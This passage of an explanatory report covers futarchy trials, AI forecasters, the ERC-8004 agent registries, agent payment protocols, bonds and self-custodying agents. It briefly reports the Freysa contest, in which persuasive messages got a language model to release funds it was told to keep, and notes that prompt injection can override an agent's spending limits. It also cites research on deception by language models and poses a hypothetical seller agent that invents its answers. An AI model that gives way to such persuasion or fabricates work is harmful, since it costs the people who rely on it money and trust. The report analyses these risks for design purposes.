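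Hanson had predicted this. He argues that when traders know someone is pushing a price for reasons other than information, they will trade against that person and push it back. But the cancellation rule reduces their reward. When the proposal failed, Hawkins's purchases in the pass market were cancelled and he got that money back. The people who sold to him there earned nothing, because their sales were cancelled too, and they would have profited only if the proposal had passed.

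Existing holders had another reason to resist, because a cheap sale would have reduced the value of their own tokens. The episode is good evidence that holders will defend a treasury against an obvious raid, but weaker evidence that outsiders will do so for profit. MetaDAO accepts that someone with enough capital can pass or block any proposal, and claims only that unpopular proposals cost more to pass.

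### Optimism's trial

In March 2025 Optimism tested futarchy against its usual committee, the Grants Council. Each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and every chosen project would receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The goal was to increase the value of the assets people deposit with projects (total value locked, or TVL) on the Superchain, a group of related networks.

Forecasters estimated how much each project's TVL would grow over 84 days if it received a grant. As Optimism explained before the launch, they bought UP tokens if they thought the current estimate was too low and DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. The five projects with the highest estimates won grants.

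The forecasters used play money. Newcomers received 50 tokens and people with a record in Optimism's governance received more. The best forecasters could win real OP. The free tokens also attracted cheats, and according to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. That left 430 forecasters, nearly nine-tenths of them new to Optimism's governance.

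| Rank | Forecasters' choice | Predicted increase in TVL | Grants Council's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket Pool | $59 million | Extra Finance |
| 2 | SuperForm | $48 million | Rocket Pool |
| 3 | Balancer & Beets | $47 million | SuperForm |
| 4 | Avantis | $44 million | Gyroscope |
| 5 | Polynomial | $41.2 million | Reservoir |

The predicted increases for the forecasters' five projects add up to about $239 million, while one commenter estimated the actual increase at about $31 million. Forecasters had no money to lose by being too optimistic. The market also opened at $50 million for every project, and the ten highest forecasts all ended between $37 million and $59 million, so traders may have stayed too close to the opening figure.

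Rocket Pool, the favourite, ended with no Superchain TVL. Only deposits with Rocket Pool itself counted, and people had apparently confused these with the use of its token elsewhere on the Superchain. The Council's experts did no better, having ranked it second.

The forecasters did better at choosing projects than at predicting amounts. TVL grew by about $32.5 million more for the five projects they chose than for the Council's five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the Council had ranked sixth, one point behind Reservoir. The forecasters also picked the worst performer on either list.

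The Council disputed even this result. One of its members wrote in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that Balancer & Beets had lost TVL when measured in ether, so its gain in dollars came from rising prices. He also complained that the Council had to rank projects without knowing how they would use the grants. Optimism answered that the Council had been free to run its usual application process, and concluded that futarchy had performed at least as well as the Council. The trial is closer to a draw, since there were only three different projects on each side and one outlier.

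Optimism also left out half of Hanson's design, the forecast of how much a project would grow without a grant. A project expected to gain $40 million with or without a grant would therefore rank above one whose expected gain a grant would raise from zero to $10 million. During the trial, a participant wrote that the market favoured mature, well-known projects, which may need a grant least.

### Predicting a choice and causing a result

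Asking about both branches would have helped, but it would not have solved a deeper problem. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, argues that a conditional price shows what to expect if people learn that a proposal has passed, which can differ from what the proposal causes.

Suppose the founders of a project are deciding whether to rent an expensive office, which would reduce the value of each token by 50 cents whatever else happens. Only the founders have seen the accounts. As far as traders know, the accounts are equally likely to be good or bad. Without the office, a token is worth $12 if they are good and $8 if they are bad. Traders also know that the founders would rent the office 80 per cent of the time with good accounts, but only 20 per cent of the time with bad ones. Renting is therefore a sign of good accounts, and the prices will be:

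Pass: 0.8 × $11.50 + 0.2 × $7.50 = $10.70

Fail: 0.2 × $12.00 + 0.8 × $8.00 = $8.80

The pass price is $1.90 higher, although the office loses money in both cases. Both prices are correct predictions, so nobody can profit by changing them.

Optimism met a similar problem when it tried to find out whether its grants had worked. Grants appeared to increase TVL, but in Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* the effect was no longer statistically significant after accounting for each project's earlier growth. The forecasters may have picked projects that were already doing well. With only five funded projects, the analysis also can't rule out that the grants had an effect.

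Hanson had raised the problem himself in 2007, using the example of a board that knows more than traders do about its chief executive. One of his remedies is to let insiders trade, so that prices include what they know. Another is to make the market's decision binding rather than advisory. If the founders had to follow the prices, renting the office would no longer be a sign of good accounts. The pass price would be $9.50 and the fail price $10, so the project would correctly reject the office.

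This answer works if the decision happens at a fixed moment and no important news arrives before then. But if traders would approve a costly expansion only if good sales figures came out before the market closed, the pass price would be high from the start, partly because approval would imply good sales. Hanson recognised this danger too, and recommended a short period for each decision.

Hanson replied to Dynomight's post in 2025 with *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, published on Overcoming Bias. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* also suggests random decisions as a solution. A DAO could announce that it will pick one proposal in 20 at random and decide it by tossing a coin. It would decide the other 19 by following the market prices and cancel all bets on them, so only bets on the randomly chosen proposal would count. Since a coin toss can't depend on hidden accounts, traders would price the office at its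 true effect.

The DAO would then make the wrong choice by coin toss about once in every 40 proposals. It might accept that for small grants but not for a merger. Traders would also have little reason to research a proposal if 95 per cent of their bets were cancelled, unless the stakes were much larger. One suggestion is to let them use the same money in many markets at once, since few of the bets would count. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that randomising does not fix futarchy, and that the organisation it governs bears the cost.

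Making some decisions at random looks like a reasonable trade-off, at least for grants. Optimism could have awarded one of its five grants by lottery in each of several rounds and gradually learned whether the grants did any good.

### Gamed goals, thin markets and disputed results

When funding depends on a metric, people have a reason to manipulate it. Hanson mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that was paid by the tonne and produced a few enormous nails. He suggests taking the median of welfare measurements from several agencies. He would also let a second market veto a policy if traders expected it to look harmful under the definition of welfare in force a year later. People who noticed a fault in the current definition could then profit by betting that voters would fix it.

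DAOs have used simpler goals, such as total value locked (TVL) and token price. TVL rises whenever the deposited tokens become more valuable, even if nobody deposits more. A token's price is harder to inflate for long, but it leaves out harm to anyone who doesn't hold the token, such as the project's users.

Proposers can also try to raise the pass price without creating equal value. For example, a proposer might promise to buy tokens at a generous price for a week if the proposal passes. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that people have to screen proposals for such tricks. This gives the reviewers a lot of power, since they could let their own malicious proposals through and block other people's.

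Thin trading is as much a risk here as in Deep Funding's market. Hanson argues that a market that controls important decisions will not stay thin, because people on both sides will want to trade. Optimism's market had 430 forecasters, but one reported that they could change the top five with 100 play tokens. Other participants warned that teams could easily coordinate to support their own projects.

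Polynomial beat Silo to the last grant by the equivalent of about $36,000 in predicted TVL, while forecasts for the winning projects were too high by an average of about $42 million. Hanson would let a market change the status quo only if the difference were clear, for instance twice the gap between buying and selling prices in each of two consecutive weeks. Optimism couldn't use such a rule because it had promised five grants and had to choose a fifth project however small the difference.

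Goals that the blockchain doesn't record also need an oracle. The prediction market Polymarket relies on UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on disputed outcomes. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how such markets settle, cites press reports of two Polymarket controversies, including one over whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit.

The other, in March 2025, concerned a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. It settled as "yes" although the two countries had not reached a deal, after one large token holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket called this an unprecedented governance attack but refused refunds. Futarchy that relies on such an oracle brings back the concentrated token voting it was meant to replace, and a voter may have money on the outcome. MetaDAO avoids this risk because its contracts depend only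 on token prices and whether a proposal passed.

### AI traders

AI forecasters could increase trading in thin markets, because they can study proposals too small to be worth a person's time. They have also become much better at forecasting. From January to April 2026, professional forecasters still narrowly beat the bots in a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. On 5 September an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

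Some of them also make money. The same article reports that the start-up FutureSearch had gained 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a US prediction market, and that a developer at the start-up Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. The developer's result is a single trader's best run, so it is weak evidence of what AI traders usually earn.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. It gives more weight to the Forecasting Research Institute's July finding that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's benchmark.

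Futarchy, however, relies on conditional questions about what will happen if a proposal passes, and these are harder to answer. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, the Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best human forecasters. Winning the Metaculus Cup therefore doesn't show that an AI can predict the effects of a DAO's proposals.

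AI traders may also add less information than the same number of independent traders would. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents all picked the same result in 92 per cent of 104 matches. Their probabilities followed the betting market's almost exactly, so they were mostly repeating a price other people had set. A new decision market has no such price to copy. If most of its traders are AI agents that rely on the opening price, a bad opening price could last.

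AI traders may also make the same errors as one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated markets with ten traders based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The traders were all right or all wrong on the same question far more often than independent traders would be. By a standard formula, ten equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. In a market, unlike a vote, one person who spots a shared error can profit by trading against it, but needs enough money to outweigh the AI traders and correct the price.

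That may become harder for ordinary members. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, told Hürriyet Daily News (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that AI systems would soon dominate sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket, leaving little profit for people without expensive tools. He sells such tools, but if he is right and the same happens in decision markets, a few firms could have most of the influence over a DAO's choices without owning any of its governance tokens.

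### When nobody voted for the decision

Supporters of futarchy can reply that traders face consequences that voters don't. People who push up the pass price of a bad measure lose money when it turns out badly, whereas a delegate who backs it may lose nothing. This gives traders a reason to be careful, though not in Optimism's trial, where they couldn't lose money. But it doesn't make them accountable, because they don't have to explain their trades to anyone and no single trader decides the outcome.

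The people who set up the market are easier to hold responsible. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of parties may determine how futarchy works and which values it serves, even if the DAO approves its use in a routine vote. At Optimism, staff drew up the list of projects, and the organisers chose the goal, published the results and answered criticism on the forum. This provides a fair degree of attribution and judgement for the design, but not for the traders who picked Rocket Pool.

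Prediction markets are weaker at explaining decisions, because a price doesn't show why traders expect an outcome. Hanson even counts this as a convenience, since voters could keep their comforting illusions about policy. AI traders could help by writing out the reasoning behind their forecasts. A DAO could require them to file it before the market closes and publish it afterwards. But a trader with a profitable method will not want to reveal it, and the written reasons may not be the ones behind the trade.

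If a decision can be undone, traders who discover a mistake can support a new proposal to reverse it. Neither MetaDAO's rules nor Optimism's trial provides redress. When a bad measure passes, the traders who supported it lose money to those who bet against them, while members who never traded are left with tokens that are worth less.

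## Identity, reputation and deposits for trading agents: ERC-8004 and agent payments

In a decision market, a smart contract holds the traders' money and settles their bets. But an agent that buys a service from an unfamiliar agent may have to pay first, with no guarantee that it will receive the service.

Suppose a travel company's agent needs to find out which of 200 hotels have step-free access, and another agent offers to phone them all for $600. The calls would cost the seller $500, so it would earn $100 by making them and $600 by making up the answers. The buyer needs a way to judge the seller before paying, and a way to recover its money if the answers turn out to be false.

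### Looking up the seller

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first version in August 2025, and registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards for agents were final.

The standard describes three registries:

| Registry | What it stores | Who may write to it | What others must do |
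|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number, an owner and a link to a description of the agent | Anyone can register an agent, and its owner or an appointed operator can update the entry | Check that the description is true |
| Reputation | Ratings, labels and links to longer reviews | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators | Decide which ratings to believe and how to combine them |
| Validation | Requests to check a piece of work, and the results | The agent's owner or operator makes a request, and only the validator it names can answer | Choose validators, and pay or punish them |

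The identity registry represents each agent as a token, which points to a file that describes the agent and lists the web addresses where it takes requests. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that the registry can prove that a file belongs to an agent, but not that the agent works as advertised or is harmless. The owner can also sell the token, and the agent's ratings go with it. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) therefore advises buyers to check for changes of ownership before they trust a good record.

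After a job, the customer can post a rating and may attach proof of payment. Customers can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible, and anyone can reply to it. An earlier version of the standard required the seller to authorise each customer's feedback in advance. Critics in the forum thread *ERC-8004* objected that this discouraged reviews without stopping Sybil attacks. The contracts now in use don't require this authorisation, and they don't calculate an official score. According to Singh, people had argued early on that a single number would invite manipulation and monopoly.

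The validation registry would help the travel company most, because a validator could phone some of the hotels itself. But developers withdrew that registry to rework it, so a buyer who wants an independent check has to arrange one elsewhere.

### What the ratings are worth

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 had both a valid description file and a listed service.

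| Blockchain | Registered agents | With a valid file and a listed service | Ratings | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 3,058 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 29,444 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 122,798 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it, then flagging wallets with a common source. This can wrongly flag independent reviewers, since a platform that pays its new users' first fees would leave the same trail. But the ratings also look automated. Some groups worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

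Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents commonly use there. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) reproduces a rating on Ethereum that gives an agent 80 points and predicts that its makers will "change the industry", but doesn't mention any work the agent did. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* also found that most feedback came from ordinary wallets and that agents rarely dealt with one another.

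Faking a good record costs very little. Suppose a seller has four ratings that average 85, and buyers trust only agents that score at least 90. Two fake ratings of 100 will raise the average to exactly 90:

(4 × 85 + 2 × 100) / 6 = 90

Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent needs only one such rating to reach 90. That costs about half a cent at the median price of a rating on Base. The contract also accepts numbers far outside the usual scale of 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

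ERC-8004 includes a warning against averaging every rating, and its summary function requires buyers to list the reviewers they want to include. This works for buyers who already know some reliable reviewers, but the travel company knows none. If it counts only ratings with proof of payment, it will have almost no ratings to read.

The manipulation may not have cost buyers much so far. Xiong and colleagues didn't establish that anyone had lost money through it, and among the agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median had received only 70 cents.

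### Proving that the agent may pay

If the travel company's agent decides to buy, it could pay through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The agent requests the service, and the seller's server replies with the price and the web error code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorisation for that sum, usually in USDC, a dollar stablecoin. A company called a facilitator then submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the fee.

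The signature proves that someone with the wallet's key approved the payment, but not that the travel company wanted it. It also covers only one payment, so it can't enforce a monthly budget. Something else has to check the budget, preferably something a deceived agent can't overrule. A limit in the agent's instructions is weak because prompt injection may override it. *APEX* (2026), a payment design for agents, puts the spending rules in a separate layer from the payment. A smart-contract wallet can also refuse payments above a limit, as the retailer's did in the earlier example of a planted payment address.

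Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses signed permissions called mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) and *ActWithin* (2026) describe the process for a purchase that the agent makes while its user is away:

1. The user approves "open" mandates, which set limits on what the agent may buy and name the key it will use. The travel company might allow up to $700 for hotel data.
2. The agent finds a seller, which signs the details of the proposed purchase.
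3. If the purchase fits the limits, the agent signs "closed" mandates with its own key. One covers the purchase, and the other states the payee, the amount and the method of payment.
4. The agent sends the purchase mandates to the seller and the payment mandates to a credential provider, which supplies the user's means of payment. They check that the agent has the authority it claims.

An AP2 mandate also has an expiry date, according to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026). The mandate's main advantage over a signature alone is that other companies can compare what the agent signed with what its user allowed. A deceived agent could still choose a dishonest seller, but these companies should reject a payment above the user's limit.

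Checking one payment against a limit is easy, but enforcing a total budget requires someone to track spending. AP2 supports total budgets and limits on repeated payments. *ActWithin* notes that the count of mandates still has to be matched to the payments that succeed. Suppose the agent sends a mandate for $600, gets no answer and signs a second one for the same amount. If both payments go through, the travel company will have spent $1,200 against a budget of $700, unless the provider counted the first payment against the budget while its outcome was unclear.

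AP2 keeps the mandates and receipts for use in disputes, so a payment is easier to explain with AP2 than with x402. But none of these records would show whether the seller had phoned the hotels.

### How much of the trade is real

x402 has support from large companies. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists Stripe, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business among those that have built it into their systems. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each.

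Most of these payments don't look like trade between independent parties. Ling and colleagues traced the money between wallets and found that 21.2 per cent of the payments, which made up 54 per cent of the value, went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. Another 63.8 per cent of payments stayed within groups of linked wallets. In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a central wallet, which sent more than 98 per cent of the money back to the address that had funded the group.

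The remaining 15 per cent of payments left these groups, but only $187,861 of that money demonstrably reached a service in x402's main catalogue. Ling and colleagues therefore put genuine trade between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The range is wide because some of the unidentified recipients may be real businesses that aren't in the catalogue, and some linked wallets may belong to a platform that holds money for real customers.

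Facilitators pay the blockchain fees, so inflating the count costs a seller almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) reports 91.5 million x402 transactions on Base and 28.2 million on Solana over a different period, but it doesn't separate real purchases from the rest. Neither count shows whether an AI agent or a simple script made a payment. AP2 card payments don't appear on a public ledger, so outsiders can't count them this way.

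The self-payments also weaken one remedy for fake ratings. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or task, but a seller can pay itself from a second wallet and cite that payment. They also propose treating wallets funded from the same source as one reviewer. This would make the trick harder, but it could also suppress ratings from honest customers who share a wallet provider.

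### How large a bond must be

A bond would give the travel company some protection even if the seller's ratings were fake. Suppose the company phones a few hotels to check the answers, and this exposes an invented list one time in five. The seller saves $500 by cheating and keeps that gain even if caught. If a caught seller loses a bond of *B* dollars, cheating costs it 0.2 × *B* on average, so honesty pays better only if

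0.2 × *B* > 500, or *B* > 2,500.

The seller must therefore post a bond of more than $2,500 to win a job worth $600. If the company catches only one cheat in 20, the bond must exceed $10,000, and at one in 100 it must exceed $50,000. Few honest sellers could afford bonds that large, so improving the checks is usually better. Catching half of all cheats would lower the threshold to $1,000.

The company can also hold back the payment until after its checks. A caught cheat then loses the $600 as well as the bond, so any bond above $1,900 is enough.

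Mistaken penalties raise the required bond. If honest sellers lose their bonds 2 per cent of the time, the bond must exceed 500 / (0.20 − 0.02), or about $2,778. An honest seller would then lose about $56 per job on average, more than half its $100 profit.

One bond may also have to cover many customers. A seller with a single $2,600 bond could cheat ten buyers at once and gain $5,000. It would have an 89 per cent chance of being caught at least once, but would lose only about $2,320 on average. One contributor to the forum thread proposed that an agent's stake should grow with the value of the tasks it can accept. To deter this kind of cheating, the stake would also have to grow with the number of jobs in progress.

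A seller can post a smaller bond if losing its good reputation would be costly. If getting caught cheating would cost the seller $1,500 in future profits, a bond of a little over $1,000 is enough, because the seller has about $2,500 at stake. But if the seller can register again for a small fee and win customers as easily as before, it loses only the bond. The expected penalty then falls to about $200, less than the $500 gain from cheating, so the bond has to go back up to $2,500. Requiring a bond for every name limits how many names a cheat can use at once, but the cheat can reuse a returned bond for the next name.

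The seller's bond must stay locked long enough for others to discover fraud. In a post on the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a developer describes a test system that allows 24 hours for challenges, or up to 48 when the network is busy. That may be enough when another computer can repeat the work to check it, but a wheelchair user who books a hotel might not discover until months later that it has steps.

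Someone also has to decide whether the seller cheated. De Rossi and colleagues leave penalties to whatever validation system an agent uses. The contributor who proposed larger stakes would let independent validators vote on complaints, then destroy part of a guilty agent's stake and give the rest to the customer. Compensation gives customers a reason to make false complaints, so destroying part of the stake is a sensible precaution. But the validators still need to be honest and well informed, and for a $600 job their time could cost more than the dispute is worth.

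*AgentValve* (2026) instead proposes limiting how much a buyer can lose to strangers. Honest agents decide how much money to risk on the agents they know. If they are willing to risk $200 in total on a dishonest agent and its associates, the agent can't increase that total by inventing a thousand more associates. But an honest newcomer with no connections can't get much business either.

### Who stands behind the key

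The travel company can recover its loss from a bond without anyone learning who the seller is. But if the loss is larger than the bond, the company needs a person or organisation it can pursue, and a number in the identity registry may not lead to one.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a fuller kind of identifier. Each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have one, linked to information that other people may need. A customer could check the system's safety certificates, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an accident. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and another group of colleagues extended this by suggesting tying an agent's actions to the legal identity of a person or company, and building shared systems to report incidents and undo harmful actions.

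An ERC-8004 description could contain much of this information, but the registry doesn't verify it. A dishonest seller can leave out its name or use a respectable company's name instead. Chan's proposal therefore depends on someone trustworthy confirming who owns the agent. Proof of which model ran would not show this, because many people can run the same model.

Personhood credentials address the narrower problem of sellers who return under new names. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described them in a 2024 paper, *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them at most one credential. The holder can use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they have a credential without giving their name. The holder has a different pseudonym on each website, so the websites can't combine their records. A holder could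 also use the credential to vouch for an AI agent.

If a marketplace required such a credential from every seller, a banned cheat could not register again under a new name, because the same credential would produce the same pseudonym there. A good reputation would then be worth protecting, and bonds could be smaller. Some people would still sell or lend their credentials, and someone with credentials from several issuers could have several pseudonyms.

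The main objection is the loss of privacy. If people had to identify themselves whenever their agents traded, the records could reveal their illnesses, politics and finances. An issuer could also exclude people it disliked or people without documents. Adler and colleagues answer that the credentials keep names hidden and that there should be several issuers, so that none has complete control. This is a good answer to the fear of surveillance, but people without documents would still need to find an issuer willing to accept them.

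But the same protection stops the travel company from finding a seller who cheated it, because a credential shows that some real person is responsible without showing which one. Someone could keep the seller's real name and release it only under a court order. The company could then identify the seller, but a leak or a corrupt official could expose everyone on file. For small purchases, a pseudonym and an adequate bond are probably enough. Requiring a verified owner seems reasonable where an agent could do more damage than its bond would cover.

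For the hotel purchase, ERC-8004 and x402 can together show which token advertised the service, which address received the $600 and which keys signed. If a known company controls those keys, the travel company knows whom to pursue. The records may not identify anyone it can pursue if the owner is anonymous or the token has changed hands since the sale. Even an owner who can be reached may be abroad or have no money, and a court may still have to decide whether they are liable for what the agent did.

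The other conditions depend less on knowing the owner. The travel company can correct its own agent by withdrawing its permission to spend, and a bond can provide redress up to its value. Explanation is incomplete because the records cover the payment but not the phone calls. Judgement is the weakest because, under the standard, nobody is responsible for hearing complaints. Ordinary card payments do better on attribution and judgement, because a company that accepts cards has usually had to prove its identity to a payment firm, and the customer can dispute the charge with a bank.

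## Agents that hold their own keys: proving what an AI did, and being able to stop it

If the hotel data had turned out to be false, the travel company would have looked for whoever controlled the seller's keys. Some developers want to avoid having such a person, so they build agents that hold their own keys, so that nobody, including the developers, can take the money or change the program. Anyone who trusts such an agent with money needs proof that it works this way, and someone may later need to stop it.

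### Who held the keys

Truth Terminal is the best-known example, but a person held its keys. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher and artist, built the chatbot on a Llama model and let it post on X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address it had posted. That October, traders created a token called GOAT in response to its posts, and the chatbot's share was soon worth more than a million dollars, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

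*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes Truth Terminal as managing its own wallet, but Ayrey wrote in a post, reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. Outsiders could not have worked out from the ledger who managed it. The Daily Dot saw that someone had moved most of Andreessen's bitcoin through a series of other wallets, but couldn't tell whether the bot was involved.

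Ayrey also influenced what the bot posted. He said it wrote every post itself, but told CIP that he chose which branches of its output to continue. According to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, he admitted that the bot was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion.

CryptoRank reported that Ayrey later set up a foundation for the bot, after a review found him legally responsible for its wallet. He hoped to make it a "sovereign, independent entity" during 2025. According to another CryptoRank report, its treasury then held more than 500 kinds of token with a paper value of $43 million, but selling most of them would have wiped out their price. Ayrey sold its Fartcoin in a private deal. Jakobson reported in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that he required the buyer to hold the tokens "responsibly".

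Ayrey's control helped accountability by providing attribution and a means of correction. Explanation was weaker, since outsiders couldn't tell his choices from the model's output. Judgement and redress depended on arrangements he had yet to make. Hu and colleagues found that people trusted such agents because they believed no human operator could manipulate them. Ayrey's control meant that some of the bot's supporters were mistaken about this.

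In the Freysa contest of November 2024, a language model controlled a prize fund and had instructions never to pay it out. Participants paid a fee for each message they sent to persuade it to release the money, and one eventually succeeded and won about $47,000.

It is harder to say who controlled Freysa's money. A smart contract held the prize, but a language model only produces text, so another program had to turn the model's decision into a payment. Whoever ran that program might have been able to change it or send the payment without running the model. Publishing the source code doesn't rule this out, because the server may be running different code.

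### Why builders want this

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had worked on self-custodying agents and analysed ten recorded talks. The builders' main reason for giving agents their own keys was distrust of people. In cryptocurrency, founders sometimes promote a token and then sell their own holdings when the price peaks. One interviewee said that investors felt safer when an agent held the keys, because no founder could do this. Others wanted to keep companies from censoring or taking over an agent, or liked having a system that could carry out a DAO's policy at any hour.

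These are sensible reasons to keep the keys away from founders, but they don't show that an AI should have them, because a simple smart contract can also lock up a founder's tokens. An AI is useful when the decisions need judgement, but its judgement is the least reliable part of the system. One developer also claimed that AIs don't trick people the way humans do, but Hu and colleagues cite research on deception by language models that contradicts this.

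The interviewees also warned that agents might pursue harmful goals, that attackers might plant false memories in them, and that there might be nobody legally responsible for the damage. Builders often had not expected these problems before launch. Hu and colleagues found interviewees through personal contacts, and most were developers, so the study is better evidence of what builders believe than of how such agents affect their users.

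Few agents support themselves yet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines such agents by their ability to acquire, manage and spend resources. It describes a path from today's agents to this type, with technical, security and governance problems still to solve.

### Attestation by a protected processor

Through remote attestation, a trusted execution environment (TEE) can show an outsider which program is running on somebody else's machine. For an agent with a wallet, the process works roughly as follows.

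1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor.
2. When the agent's program loads into the protected area, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code.
3. The program generates the wallet's private key inside the protected area and never sends it out.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the code's fingerprint and the wallet's public address.
5. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then build the program from its published source code and see whether the fingerprints match.

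Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an agent built this way. Its developers say they never had access to its private credentials, and that anyone can check this by repeating the last step. They found its X account harder to hand over than its wallet. Even if only the agent knows the password, X can still suspend the account.

Attestation shows that a genuine processor loaded a particular program and that this program controls the wallet, but someone still has to read the code to check it for back doors. Attestation covers the AI model only if the model also runs inside a TEE. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that agents' models and much of their activity were still on centralised platforms. If an agent sends its questions to an AI company, attestation can show what the agent sent and received, but not which model the company used.

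The main advantage of TEEs is speed. Xia and colleagues think TEEs can run any model on ordinary commercial hardware. Older versions of Intel's TEE had only about 90 megabytes of fast protected memory, far too little for a language model, but Nvidia's newer graphics processors also have protected modes. In one test with an image classifier, using memory better cut the running time from 26 times that of an unprotected run to 1.09 times. TEEs are also the most widely used method for verifying an AI's work. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related use by block builders, who assemble the transactions in each new block. They can run their software in a TEE to commit to a stated method without relying on the courts.

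Anyone relying on a trusted execution environment (TEE) has to trust its manufacturer. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that extracted secrets from Intel's and AMD's TEEs by tapping a computer's memory, and both companies replied that they do not promise protection against attackers with physical access. This is a serious problem for an agent that runs on volunteers' computers, because every volunteer has physical access. A volunteer who extracted the wallet's key could spend the money from another machine, and the ledger would show an ordinary payment.

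### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The operator first publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Software then translates the model into a very long list of equations. After each run, the operator produces a short proof that the stated input and output satisfy these equations with the fingerprinted parameters. A smart contract can check the proof without seeing the parameters.

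Checking can be far quicker than running the model because a random test can catch almost any error. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose an operator claims that matrix *A* times matrix *B* equals matrix *C*, and each has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 69 billion. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

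*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

This takes only 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million, multiplications. If even one entry in *C* is wrong, the test will almost certainly detect it, as long as *r* comes from a large enough range. Proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, which also keep the parameters secret.

Producing the proof is much slower. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM can prove a 13-billion-parameter model's run on a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) in just under 15 minutes. zkPyTorch takes 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours to prove. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because zkLLM handles the whole text at once, but both systems are too slow for an agent that has to respond within seconds. In their comparison of methods, Xia and colleagues put the practical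 limit at about one billion parameters, far below the size of leading models.

Users must still trust the mathematics and the software that translates the model into equations. They also have to know which model the fingerprint belongs to. If the parameters are public, anyone can compute the model's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the proof. If they are secret, the proof shows only that the operator used the same model each time, which could be a cheaper model than the one it claims to run.

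### Rerunning the model and settling disputes

A cheaper method accepts a result unless somebody challenges it.

1. The operator publishes the input, the output and the model's fingerprint, and posts a bond.
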